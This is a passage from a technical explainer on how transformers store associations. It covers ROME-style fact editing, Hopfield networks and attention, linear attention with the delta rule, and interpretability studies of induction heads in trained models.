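| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described Curie as a physician in other contexts, but it still gave physics as Robert Millikan's field. Each edit works in only one direction, so linking the Space Needle to Seattle and Seattle to the Space Needle takes two edits, as expected of a hetero-associative memory.

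### What a successful edit proves

These results show that adding one outer product to a feed-forward matrix can be enough to make a trained model recall a new fact in varied wordings, but not that the original fact was stored in that matrix.

Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose the layer. This method adds noise to the subject's embeddings, which usually makes the model's answer wrong, and then restores the original activations at one place to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. On average, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers recovered the most probability at the subject's last token. Edits at that token in the middle layers also generalised best, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

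The agreement disappears for individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing for 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall. At layer 6, ROME's default, the tracing effect's correlation with edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing often pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods usually change, yet ROME achieved over 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last.

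This can happen because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edited layer can add a vector strong enough to outweigh the old answer, wherever that answer comes from. Hase and colleagues also tried a version of editing closer to tracing, in which noise is added to the subject and the edit aims to restore the true answer. Tracing then predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

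Causal tracing is limited because it measures which activations carry information about the answer, and these may pass on something that an earlier layer retrieved. Hase and colleagues also restored several adjacent layers at a time. The lack of correlation is therefore good evidence against using edits to confirm tracing, but it does not establish where the facts are stored. The trade-off in Nichani and colleagues' task suggests that a fact need not have a single location.

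### When edits accumulate

A single edit barely disturbs the rest of the memory, but the disturbances add up. A second edit with key k₂ changes the output for an earlier edited key k₁ by Λ₂ times (C⁻¹k₂) · k₁. If C was estimated before any edits, it gives no extra weight to preserving the output for k₁.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that many editors of this type fail within a few thousand sequential edits. The failure of MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once, coincided with rapid growth in the size of the edited weights. The proposed remedy rescales each new value vector to a length typical of the original model while keeping its direction. It was the only method tested that did not clearly deteriorate over two full sets of about 19,000 and 21,000 edits, applied one at a time.

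Small edits can also do damage. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's internal representations vary very little in some directions, so an edit can be small overall but large compared with the normal signal there. If those directions stayed fixed, the damage would grow in proportion to the number of edits. But in measurements on several models, the directions moved quickly as edits accumulated, which suggests that repeated editing reorganises the representations as well as adding noise to them.

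However, accumulating edits is not always harmful. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) compares the same late edits with and without the earlier ones, using editing methods that share a normalisation step. With this step, the earlier edits made the later ones more stable. The updates stayed limited in size and became nearly orthogonal to each other, so they interfered less.

The total number of edits doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that after 10,000 edits, leading sequential methods perform much worse than batch editing, which solves for all the new pairs together and still works. This suggests the weights have room for the new pairs but the sequential methods combine them badly, much as a Hebbian sum can fail on pairs that a better matrix would store. The paper also gives a sequential algorithm that, after every edit, produces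 exactly the same model as batch editing on all the edits so far.

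## Hopfield networks and memory held in the context

The pairs that training or editing stores in a weight matrix persist across inputs. A transformer also has a memory of the current context, which attention searches at run time. Researchers often call attention a Hopfield network. In the result behind that name, the stored patterns are the vectors in the context, not the attention weights.

### Completing a damaged pattern

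The physicist John Hopfield described the classical network in 1982. It has d units, each set to +1 or −1, and stores n patterns x₁, …, xₙ of the same form in the matrix

W = Σₚ xₚxₚᵀ

This is the Hebbian sum of an auto-associative memory, so W is symmetric. Recall starts from a state s, such as a damaged copy of a pattern, and repeatedly sets units to the sign of the corresponding entry of Ws. In most versions a unit has no connection to itself, and updating one unit at a time then never raises the energy, which up to a constant is

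E(s) = −½ sᵀWs = −½ Σₚ (xₚ · s)²

The state eventually settles in a local minimum of the energy, ideally at a stored pattern.

For example, eight units can store x₁ = (+, +, +, +, −, −, −, −) and x₂ = (+, −, +, −, +, −, +, −), which are orthogonal. If the first sign of x₁ flips, the damaged state s has a dot product of 6 with x₁ and −2 with x₂, so its energy is −20. Ws is 6x₁ − 2x₂, and each entry has the same sign as the matching entry of x₁. One round of updates therefore restores x₁ and lowers the energy to −32.

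The network can hold about 0.14d random patterns if a few wrong entries are acceptable. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, explain that beyond this point several patterns contribute similar amounts to the energy, and their minima merge into one that matches none of them. If every pattern must be stable and recalled without errors, the limit falls to about d/(4 log d).

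### Why a pair store holds more

A pair store in a transformer uses the same kind of sum, but almost everything else about it differs.

| | Hopfield network | Pair store |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | a pattern with itself | an input with a different output |
| Matrix | symmetric | usually not symmetric |
| Recall | repeated updates | one multiplication |
| Success | the state settles at the pattern | the right partner scores highest |
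| Capacity at d = 128, Hebbian sum, no errors | about 7 | about 350 |
| Capacity at d = 128, less strict | about 18, with a few wrong entries | about 1,160, with the best matrix |

The large difference in capacity comes mostly from how success is defined. A Hopfield network has to get each of the d entries right. In each entry of Ws, the stored pattern contributes a signal of size d and the other patterns contribute interference of about √(nd), so the interference is small relative to the signal only if n is well below d.

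A pair store only has to pick an output from a fixed list. Each candidate's score is the sum of all d entries of the retrieved vector, weighted by the candidate's own entries. For the right candidate, the signal terms all add up, while the interference terms have random signs and partly cancel. This improves the ratio of signal to interference by a factor of √d, so n can grow to order d², up to a logarithmic factor.

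Counting bits gives the same answer. Reproducing a random pattern takes d bits, so d² entries can hold about d patterns, whereas choosing one of n outputs takes only log₂ n bits. The pair store doesn't have to hold the output vectors, because the model stores them in its unembedding matrix.

The two kinds of memory are related. If an input u and an output v are joined into a single pattern, the pattern's outer product with itself has four blocks, uuᵀ, uvᵀ, vuᵀ and vvᵀ. A pair store would contain the block vuᵀ. Krotov and Hopfield used a joined pattern to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 units for the pixels and 10 for the label. They held the pixels fixed and updated the label units once.

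### Sharper energies

Krotov and Hopfield increased the capacity by replacing the square in the energy with a faster-growing function F:

E(s) = −Σₚ F(xₚ · s)

They call the result a dense associative memory. To update a unit, the network chooses whichever of the unit's two possible values gives the lower energy. With F(z) = zʳ, the number of random patterns it can store grows as d^(r−1). For d = 128 units and almost no errors, their formula gives about 13 patterns for r = 2 (the classical network) and about 560 for r = 3. The higher power helps because it shrinks small overlaps relative to a close match, as in a nonlinear feed-forward layer.

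Higher powers also let the network store combinations. Krotov and Hopfield's example is the exclusive-or function, which has the same structure as the four facts about Anna and Ben that no linear store can hold. Three units can represent the person, the relation and the city. With r = 2, all eight states have an energy of −12, so the network cannot distinguish facts from false statements. With r = 3, the four facts have an energy of −24 and the four false statements have an energy of +24.

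The extra capacity requires extra storage. For r above 2, a d-by-d matrix no longer determines the energy, so the network has to store its patterns separately or use a larger array. About d² patterns of length d contain d³ numbers. In 2017 Demircigil and colleagues took F to be the exponential function, which allows about 2^(d/2) binary patterns, but a network storing that many can correct almost no errors in its input.

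### One update and one attention head

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to patterns with continuous values. Up to a constant, their energy is

E(s) = −(1/β) log Σₚ exp(β xₚ · s) + ½ |s|²

The quadratic term stops the state from growing without limit. Their update never raises this energy, and it closely resembles attention:

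| | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hopfield update | new s = Σₚ softmaxₚ(β xₚ · s) xₚ |
| Attention | output = Σₛ softmaxₛ(q · kₛ / √d_head) vₛ |

The formulas agree if the state is the query, the stored patterns are both the keys and the values, and β is 1/√d_head. A matrix applied after the update can then turn the retrieved keys into values.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that such a network can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with d. The patterns must be random and of equal length, K√(d − 1). A pattern counts as stored if the updates converge to a single point near it from everywhere in a surrounding sphere, and if the spheres of different patterns do not overlap. With probability 1 − p, the number stored is at least

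√p · c^((d−1)/4)

where c depends on d, p and the product βK², and must exceed a certain minimum.

This guarantee is much weaker for an ordinary attention head than the word "exponential" suggests. The table shows what the theorem guarantees in 64 dimensions with β = 1/8 and p = 0.001.

| Length of the patterns | Number guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 8 (entries with variance 1) | none, because c is too small |
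| 22 | 5 |
| 67 | 1.7 million |

A head may exceed these lower bounds. Training can also lengthen the queries and keys, much as the induction circuit needs large multipliers on its key matrices.

Retrieval in a single update requires well-separated patterns. The separation Δ of xᵢ is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. If the state starts at xᵢ, the other N − 1 patterns together receive at most (N − 1)e^(−βΔ) of the softmax weight. Ramsauer and colleagues prove a similar bound for states that start near xᵢ.

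If several patterns are similar to each other and far from the rest, the update converges to a metastable state near their average. If no pattern stands out, it converges close to the average of all of them. Ramsauer and colleagues report that attention heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over all patterns, while heads in higher layers average over subsets. Attention therefore does not always retrieve a single item, as it does in an induction head.

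### How induction uses both memories

The patterns in Ramsauer and colleagues' result come from the current input, so a new prompt replaces all of them. The context length limits their number, and N patterns take up N vectors. The theorem is therefore about context memory and does not apply to the number of pairs that a weight memory such as a QK or OV matrix can store, which is limited to order d² regardless of context length.

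Induction reads the weights, then the context, then the weights again. In the example with a at positions 5 and 20 and b at position 6, the matching store first converts the current token's embedding into its mark:

(W_K²)ᵀ w_E(a) = w₁(a)

Softmax then compares w₁(a) with the vectors in the context. Position 6 holds

x₆ = w_E(b) + p₆ + w₁(a) + p′₅

so w₁(a) is a fragment of x₆. If the attention is sharp, one Hopfield update starting from this fragment returns nearly all of x₆, including the embedding of b. This step really is pattern completion. Finally, the output store converts b's embedding into b's output embedding.

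Completion can retrieve b from a only because the previous-token head has added a's mark to b's position and the matching store has turned the query into that mark. The Hopfield description covers only the middle step, since the other two are ordinary hetero-associative recall from weights.

### Objections to the equivalence

The most obvious difference from Hopfield networks is that attention has separate keys and values. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) and *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) both state the match between the two for a single head whose projection matrices are identities. Adding a value matrix after the update extends the match only to values that a matrix can compute from the keys. For instance, if an induction head's key matrix kept only the marks, no later matrix could recover b from the keys. An ordinary head avoids this by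 computing its values directly from the residual stream.

With separate values, repeating the update may not make sense either. The output of an induction head is close to w_U(b), which is not a query for the same memory. The update is also no longer guaranteed to lower the Hopfield energy.

A second objection is that a Hopfield network repeats its update until the state settles, but an attention layer runs only once. It then adds its output to the residual stream and passes the sum to a layer with different weights. Ramsauer and colleagues reply that one update is enough when the patterns are well separated. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* points out that softmax cannot converge exactly to a stored pattern, because every other pattern keeps some weight, and proposes sparse alternatives that can.

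Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, give a different reply, which is that a single update may be better than many. Their model receives a set of clean vectors from an unknown distribution and one noisy vector from the same distribution, and has to estimate the clean version of the noisy one. If all the clean vectors have the same length and the noise has variance σ², the estimate with the lowest expected squared error approaches the following as the context grows:

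Σₜ xₜ exp(xₜ · q / σ²) / Σₜ exp(xₜ · q / σ²)

where q is the noisy vector. This is softmax attention with β = 1/σ², and also one gradient step on a Hopfield energy built from the context.

A one-dimensional case shows why more updates can increase the error. Suppose the clean value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise has variance 1, and the noisy observation is 0.5. One update gives tanh(0.5), or about 0.46, which has the lowest possible expected squared error, 0.79. Choosing the nearest stored value, +1, gives an expected squared error of 1.08. Further updates give 0.43, 0.41 and so on towards 0, where the estimate no longer depends on the observation and the expected squared error is 1.

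Smart and colleagues also trained one-layer models on vectors from subspaces, spheres and clusters in 16 dimensions, with 500 clean vectors in each prompt. In all three cases, the trained matrices were close to multiples of the identity. For subspaces, the theory predicts that the product of the two multiples is 1/3, and training gave 0.327.

This is good evidence that attention can learn to perform a Hopfield update when the task requires one. But the task is unusually favourable to the comparison, because the query, keys and values are all vectors of the same kind. In a language model, the projection matrices determine what counts as a match and what the head returns, and the Hopfield formula does not specify these matrices.

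### A matrix written during the input

Without softmax, a context memory can also be a sum of outer products. Each value's weight is then simply q · kₛ, and the output at position t is

Σₛ (q · kₛ) vₛ = (Σₛ vₛkₛᵀ) q

The matrix in brackets is a Hebbian sum of the pairs in the context. The model can update it one token at a time:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ

This is linear attention in its simplest form. Its state S has a fixed size, whereas the list of keys and values in softmax attention grows with the context.

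In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber point out that Schmidhuber had proposed almost the same mechanism in the early 1990s. In the earlier work, a "slow" network learns by gradient descent to change the "fast" weights of another network while it processes an input. In linear attention, the slow weights include W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the fast weights are the state S.

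| | Weight matrix | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pairs | training data | current input | current input |
| Form of the memory | d-by-d matrix | d-by-d matrix | list of keys and values |
| Size as the context grows | fixed | fixed | grows |

The induction task with linear attention shows the difference between the two kinds of memory. Suppose each position's key is the mark of the previous token and its value is the embedding of the current one. After "a b", the state contains the outer product w_E(b) w₁(a)ᵀ. The state, a matrix that the model builds anew for each input, now stores a pair that none of the trained weights store. It is in effect a bigram table of the current context, in which a pair that occurs twice is stored twice as strongly.

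### Correcting the memory before writing

The additive rule never changes what it has already written. If a key's value changes from v₁ to v₂, the state returns their sum. Schlag and colleagues therefore use the delta rule, which first retrieves the value currently paired with the key and then writes only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

Here βₜ, which is unrelated to the β in softmax, is a writing strength between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input. If kₜ has length 1 and βₜ = 1, querying the new state with kₜ returns exactly vₜ.

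The first two pairs of the earlier two-dimensional example show how the delta rule reduces interference. The keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and their values are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). After the first write, the state returns v₁ for k₁ under both rules. Because k₂ overlaps with k₁, the state also returns (0.6, 0) for k₂ before the second pair is written. The additive rule still adds v₂k₂ᵀ, while the delta rule subtracts (0.6, 0) from v₂ and adds (−0.6, 1)k₂ᵀ. The table shows what the state returns for each key when the writing strength is 1.

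| | Additive, k₁ | Additive, k₂ | Delta, k₁ | Delta, k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each pair once | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| After each pair twice | (2, 1.2) | (1.2, 2) | (0.87, 0.22) | (0, 1) |

After one write of each pair, the delta rule has removed the interference for k₂ and reduced the total squared error from 0.72 to 0.49. Retrieval of the older pair is less reliable, however, because v₁ now scores only 0.04 more than v₂ for k₁, compared with 0.4 under the additive rule. A second round increases this margin to 0.65. Further rounds converge to the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which retrieves both pairs exactly. Under the additive rule, a second round only doubles every score.

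*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes both rules as gradient steps. The additive rule increases the dot product of Sk and v, which has no upper limit, while the delta rule reduces the squared distance between Sk and v. The two rules differ much as a single step on the correlation loss differs from a least-squares fit, except that the model takes each step as it processes the input, and each pair usually appears only once.

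Later models combine the delta rule with forgetting. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole state before each correction, and Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate decay rate for each dimension of the key (*KDA+*, 2026). Both still have limited capacity. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) points out that once the number of pairs exceeds this capacity, new writes overwrite old ones along the directions their keys share. The paper adds a small cache of exact keys and values for the tokens that required the largest corrections.

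### Why softmax is more selective

Zhong and colleagues compare linear attention and softmax attention by how much noise the retrieved vector contains. They assume N random Gaussian keys and a query equal to one of them, and divide the squared length of the noise by that of the signal. The kernel is the function that turns q · k into a weight. The table's last column gives the ratio of noise to signal for 200 pairs in 64 dimensions.

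| Kernel | Noise ÷ signal | N = 200, d = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | N/d | 3.1 |
| ReLU, as in feed-forward layers | N/(2d) | 1.6 |
| Exponential, as in softmax | N/exp(2(√d − 1)) | 0.0002 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that linear attention can reliably hold only about d pairs. That limit is right if the retrieved vector itself must be accurate, but too low if a later layer only has to choose the value from a list. In the example, the noise spreads over 64 directions, so a typical wrong candidate scores about 0.22 when the right one scores about 1, and the later layer will usually still choose the right value.

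The softmax figure holds only when the query matches its key exactly. If the query has the same length but overlaps with its key only half as much, the ratio rises from 0.0002 to 0.5. Partial matches are normal in a transformer because each position holds a sum of several vectors.

The exponential kernel can also be written as an outer-product memory. Since exp(q · k) is the sum of (q · k)ᵐ/m! over all powers m, it equals the dot product of two infinitely long vectors, φ(q) and φ(k), where φ(x) contains all products of the entries of x. Before normalisation, softmax attention is therefore linear attention with the state Σₛ vₛφ(kₛ)ᵀ. No finite matrix can hold this state exactly, so a model stores the list of keys and values.

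Normalisation complicates the comparison. Zhong and colleagues approximate softmax attention as a memory in which the pair at position t enters with weight 1/t, and so does *GatedFWA* (Liu, Bai and Bouganis, 2025). Zhong and colleagues infer that the memory might eventually stop changing in a very long context. The approximation fits spread-out attention, where the softmax denominator grows in proportion to the context length, but not an induction head with a sharp match, where a single term dominates the denominator.

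The kernel also affects how many heads a layer should have. Adler cites a GPT-2 training experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which merging heads at a fixed model width improved linear attention but made softmax attention worse. Linear retrieval is noisy and seems to benefit from longer keys, whereas softmax can work with its dimensions divided among many heads.

### How much a fixed state can hold

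Managing the state better does not make it larger. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) emphasises that every variant with a d-by-d state has only d² numbers to work with, and therefore proposes a three-dimensional state. It also notes, as an advantage of such memories, that recall deteriorates gradually when they are too full.

More dimensions do not always help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, study Hebbian sums whose keys pass through R random nonlinear features. For random values, the cosine between the retrieved vector and the correct one is about

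1 / √(1 + (N − 1)/R + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ²)

where Kᵢⱼ is the overlap of keys i and j under the chosen kernel. Additional features reduce the second term but not the third. If 100 other keys each have an overlap of 0.1 with the query's key, the third term is 1, and the cosine cannot exceed 0.71 for any R. The remedy is then to change the keys or the kernel. The formula matched Zhang and colleagues' measurements on image and medical-scan embeddings well, although they tested only exact keys as queries.

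In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured the capacity of trained models. Each sequence listed random key–value pairs and then asked for the values of several keys. With 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values, both plain linear attention and DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, learned to retrieve about S/32 pairs, where S here is the number of entries in the state. The number of other parameters had little effect.

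This result supports a capacity of order d² pairs rather than a limit of d. The heuristic for the best matrix, adapted to 4,096 candidate values, gives about S/17 pairs, and the trained models reached roughly half of that. With a vocabulary four times as large, plain linear attention retrieved about S/36 pairs, a small decrease, as expected if capacity depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

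From these results, Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer of their language models, trained on the same task, could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, a single DeltaNet layer retrieved 3,442 and a plain linear layer retrieved 3,018, so the delta rule helped modestly at this scale.

Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, found that a small DeltaNet variant recalled 32 new pairs with 99.95 per cent accuracy, and with 99.89 per cent accuracy after more than 1,500 tokens of filler. Each of its two states had 64 by 64 entries, so by the S/32 estimate even one should hold about 128 pairs. The result shows that a fixed state can keep pairs for a long time, but not how many it can hold. It also does not show an advantage over softmax attention, because the comparison transformer never learned the task.

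In ordinary language modelling, fixed-state models recall much less than these tests suggest they could. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. They then measured how much higher the loss was with four kinds of linear attention than with softmax on the second occurrence of rare words. The loss was 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher when the first occurrence was at least 512 tokens back and followed a different word, and 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher when the same word preceded both occurrences (the induction pattern).

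Changing the prompt had a similar effect. The researchers replaced the answers in the supporting text of TriviaQA questions, so that the models had to read the new answers from the context. When asked the original question, the softmax model gave the new answer in 16.4 per cent of cases and Kimi Delta Attention in 14.4 per cent. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the text, the figures rose to 73.8 and 60.3 per cent.

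Since the states have room for thousands of pairs, capacity alone probably does not explain the gap. Only about 1.7 per cent of the tokens in a sample of the text completed a rare pair from earlier in the same context, so ordinary training rarely rewards this kind of recall. For the last 20 per cent of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict from a longer context. Together, these changes closed the long-distance gap on rare pairs between the models and a softmax model with standard training. The size of the state stayed the same, and general language modelling became slightly worse.

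## Whether trained language models store pairs this way

Language models learn their embeddings from text along with their other weights, whereas Bietti and colleagues froze random embeddings in most of their experiments. Treating an ordinary model's weight matrices as associative memories therefore requires three assumptions that the small experiments partly guaranteed. The first is that embeddings act as arbitrary keys, meaning they are nearly orthogonal and don't indicate which tokens belong together. The second is that the matrix between two sets of embeddings stores the pairs, with coefficients that one could work out in advance. The third is that the model uses those pairs to make predictions.

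These premises can fail separately. A matrix may contain all the expected pairs but hardly affect the output. A model may also recall every pair correctly even though no matrix stores a list of them, because its embeddings contain the information. Theory offers little guidance about the embeddings because, as Vural and colleagues point out, much of the work on how transformers learn assumes orthogonal or one-hot embeddings to keep the gradients tractable.

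### Weights calculated from word counts

If the coefficients in a trained matrix come from the training text, we should be able to calculate them by counting words. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* for a transformer that has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, with all its matrices trained at once. They follow the largest term of the gradient through the first steps of training and find that the weights combine three tables of word statistics. The examples come from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. N is the vocabulary size.

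| Table | Entry for tokens i and j | Strongly linked words |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram, B | P(i followed by j) − P(i)/N | "red" with "ball", "car", "truck" |
| Interchangeability, BᵀB | how similar the words just before i are to those just before j, weighted by frequency | "happy" with "sad", "excited" |
| Context, C | how often j appears anywhere before i, relative to an average | "fish" with "pond", "lake" |

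After s steps of size η, starting from weights close to zero, the matrices in every layer are approximately

output matrix ≈ s η B

value matrix ≈ ½ s(s − 1) η² CᵀBᵀ

QK matrix ≈ (1/24) s(s − 1)(s − 2)(3s − 1) η⁴ Q

Here a token's row vector multiplies each matrix from the left. Q is another combination of the same tables, and its entry for two tokens is large if the presence of one helps predict what comes right after the other. The weights for relative position follow the same formula as the QK matrix, with distances in place of tokens.

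In these formulas, the output matrix changes on the first step, the value matrix on the second and the QK matrix on the third, because the gradients for the value and QK matrices contain the matrices that have to change before them. After five steps with η = 0.005, their multipliers are 0.025, 0.00025 and 0.00000002, respectively. In the three-step theorem of Bietti and colleagues, the output matrix is also learned before attention, but the matrices are trained one at a time.

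The formulas also differ from a plain list of pairs. When a head attends to a token, the value and output matrices together multiply its vector by CᵀBᵀB. For "pond", Cᵀ gives the words that tend to come after it in a text, such as "fish", and BᵀB spreads their scores to words used in similar places. The head can therefore raise the score of a word that never followed "pond" in training, even though all the input vectors are orthogonal.

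Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared each learned matrix with its formula by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two matrices are positive multiples of each other. With η = 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With η = 0.05, it was at least 0.9 for every matrix after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for guessing at random among the 3,000 words, to 5.35.

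The agreement lasts far longer than the five steps the theorem covers for this model at the smaller step size. One pass through the data takes 32 steps. The theorem's error bound for the QK matrix is also larger than the predicted term, so the support for the QK formula comes from the experiment.

Im and colleagues tested whether the model uses the predicted pairs by removing the part of each matrix that matches its formula, one matrix at a time.

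| Matrix changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.35 |
| QK matrix of one layer | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| Value matrix of one layer | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Output matrix | 8.29 |

The model depends heavily on the predicted pairs in its output and value matrices but hardly uses those in its QK matrices, even though the QK matrices also match their formula. Im and colleagues expected this because the changes to attention are the smallest. Still, it means a close match between a matrix and its predicted pairs is poor evidence that the pairs matter.

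These results answer the objection that any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products, but they do not test whether embeddings act as arbitrary keys. The theory assumes that every token has a one-hot vector, so the keys are orthogonal and the model needs as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary.

### The comparison with Pythia

Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, is a more realistic test. It has feed-forward layers, many heads and far fewer dimensions than tokens, so its matrices cannot be compared directly with the formulas. Im and colleagues passed each token through the model by itself and recorded its vector at every layer. For attention, they averaged the QK matrices of all the heads in a layer and used the recorded vectors to turn the average into a token-by-token table. They compared the covariance matrix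 of this table with that of Q. For the value formula, they compared the covariance matrix of each layer's output vectors with that of CᵀBᵀ. The word statistics came from 100,000 samples of web text.

Early in training, agreement with the formulas was strong in every layer for the embeddings, and in every layer except the first for attention. The weights then drifted away from the formulas, starting with the earlier layers. The heads in layer 2 came to resemble the formula later than those in layers 13 and 24, and the heads in layer 13 were the first to diverge from each other.

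The Pythia results are good evidence that a language model soon learns which words resemble each other in the way that word counts predict, but much weaker evidence that it stores particular pairs. The test compares covariance matrices, which show which tokens have similar associations in a table, but not what those associations are. If a table pairs each token with exactly one partner, always with the same strength, its covariance matrix is the same whatever the partners are, so the comparison would give the same result even if every pair were wrong. Averaging the heads also hides any head that stores its own list. Because each token enters without a context, the test omits the marks of previous tokens that induction heads match.

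### Reading induction heads from their weights

Researchers usually identify induction heads by running the model on repeated random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues did. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), for instance, multiplies a score for attention to the right position by a score for how much the OV matrix then raises the right token. Such scores measure a head's behaviour in a particular test, but they don't show which pairs in its weights produce that behaviour.

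The OV matrix is the easier one to read. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) computes the token-by-token table described earlier. It examines chosen parts of the table, such as the rows for countries, because there are far too many possible subsets of rows to search. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) uses the same kind of table for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text.

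*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tested how well Claude could identify the heads of small transformers from their weights alone. Without being told to, Claude computed the QK and OV products of every head and studied their spectra. For the model of Python code, it named the one true copying head in all five attempts, but it also named three other heads in the same layer as copying heads, and it never found the previous-token head. A copying head evidently produces a recognizable pattern in its OV matrix, though other heads can produce a similar one.

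*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) proposes a measure, for the QK matrix, of how strongly a head's attention depends on rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to position. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with low values tended to have high induction scores, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. In every model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30 per cent of heads with the lowest values. The matching store should have a low value because it compares tokens regardless of their positions. However, many heads with low values do not perform induction, and the measure does not show what a head matches.

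### Pairs of features

Reading a QK matrix token by token assumes that tokens are the right units. Sparse autoencoders provide another set of units, called features, which are directions in the residual stream that researchers label by the texts in which they are active. If the stream is a sum of feature vectors fᵢ plus a remainder, the attention score becomes

score = Σᵢⱼ zᵢ yⱼ sᵢⱼ + other terms, with sᵢⱼ = (W_Q fᵢ) · (W_K fⱼ) / √d_head

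where zᵢ is the activity of feature i at the attending position and yⱼ that of feature j at the attended position. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the numbers sᵢⱼ depend only on the weights and the features, while the activities come from the current input. The table of sᵢⱼ is the QK table from before, with features in place of tokens.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Their example of induction is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In an earlier layer, certain heads attend from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it and turn an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature, as the construction of Bietti and colleagues predicts.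 But most of these heads' attention score comes from first-name features at "Sally" and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the position before, so the heads do not simply attend one position back.

The later heads match more than the mark, and their scores come largely from features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by scaling down the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", only where it enters the attention scores of selected heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This shows that the model uses the feature in its attention, which no table of weights could establish. Producing this change in output required altering between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When the attention of the other heads was frozen, altering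 fewer than half as many was enough.

A match on "name of an aunt or uncle" cannot by itself distinguish Sally from another aunt in the same text. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the heads also used the more exact match. "Mary" features at the end of the prompt interacted with "token after Mary" features at "Sue". Aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions interacted separately with each other, and the mixed combinations contributed little. This part of the score therefore has at least two independent outer products, one of which is close to the term w_E(Mary) w₁(Mary)ᵀ in the matching store. The evidence is detailed but comes from individual prompts. The decomposition also explains the score at each position separately, whereas attention depends on how the scores at different positions compare.

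*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests the outer products more directly, because it splits a 67-million-parameter language model into components that are outer products. A matrix can have more of these components than it has rows or columns. Training selects them so that only a few matter for any input and removing any combination of the others, even the most damaging one, changes the output little. This requirement makes the decomposition much more informative than an arbitrary sum of outer products. Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the QK matrix into pairs, each with one vector on the query side and one on the key side.

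Few of the vectors in the published examples stand for single tokens. The pair behind attention to recent tokens has a query component that matters for 96.7 per cent of tokens and a key component that matters for 99.8 per cent. This pair cannot distinguish one token from another, and it favours recent tokens because the rotation makes its score highest at short distances. Another key component responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and a few common words, which make up about 16 per cent of all tokens. One query component responds to some uses of verbs such as "is" and "seems". The model's attention therefore consists of identifiable outer products, but they pair categories rather than single tokens, and several heads share each of them.

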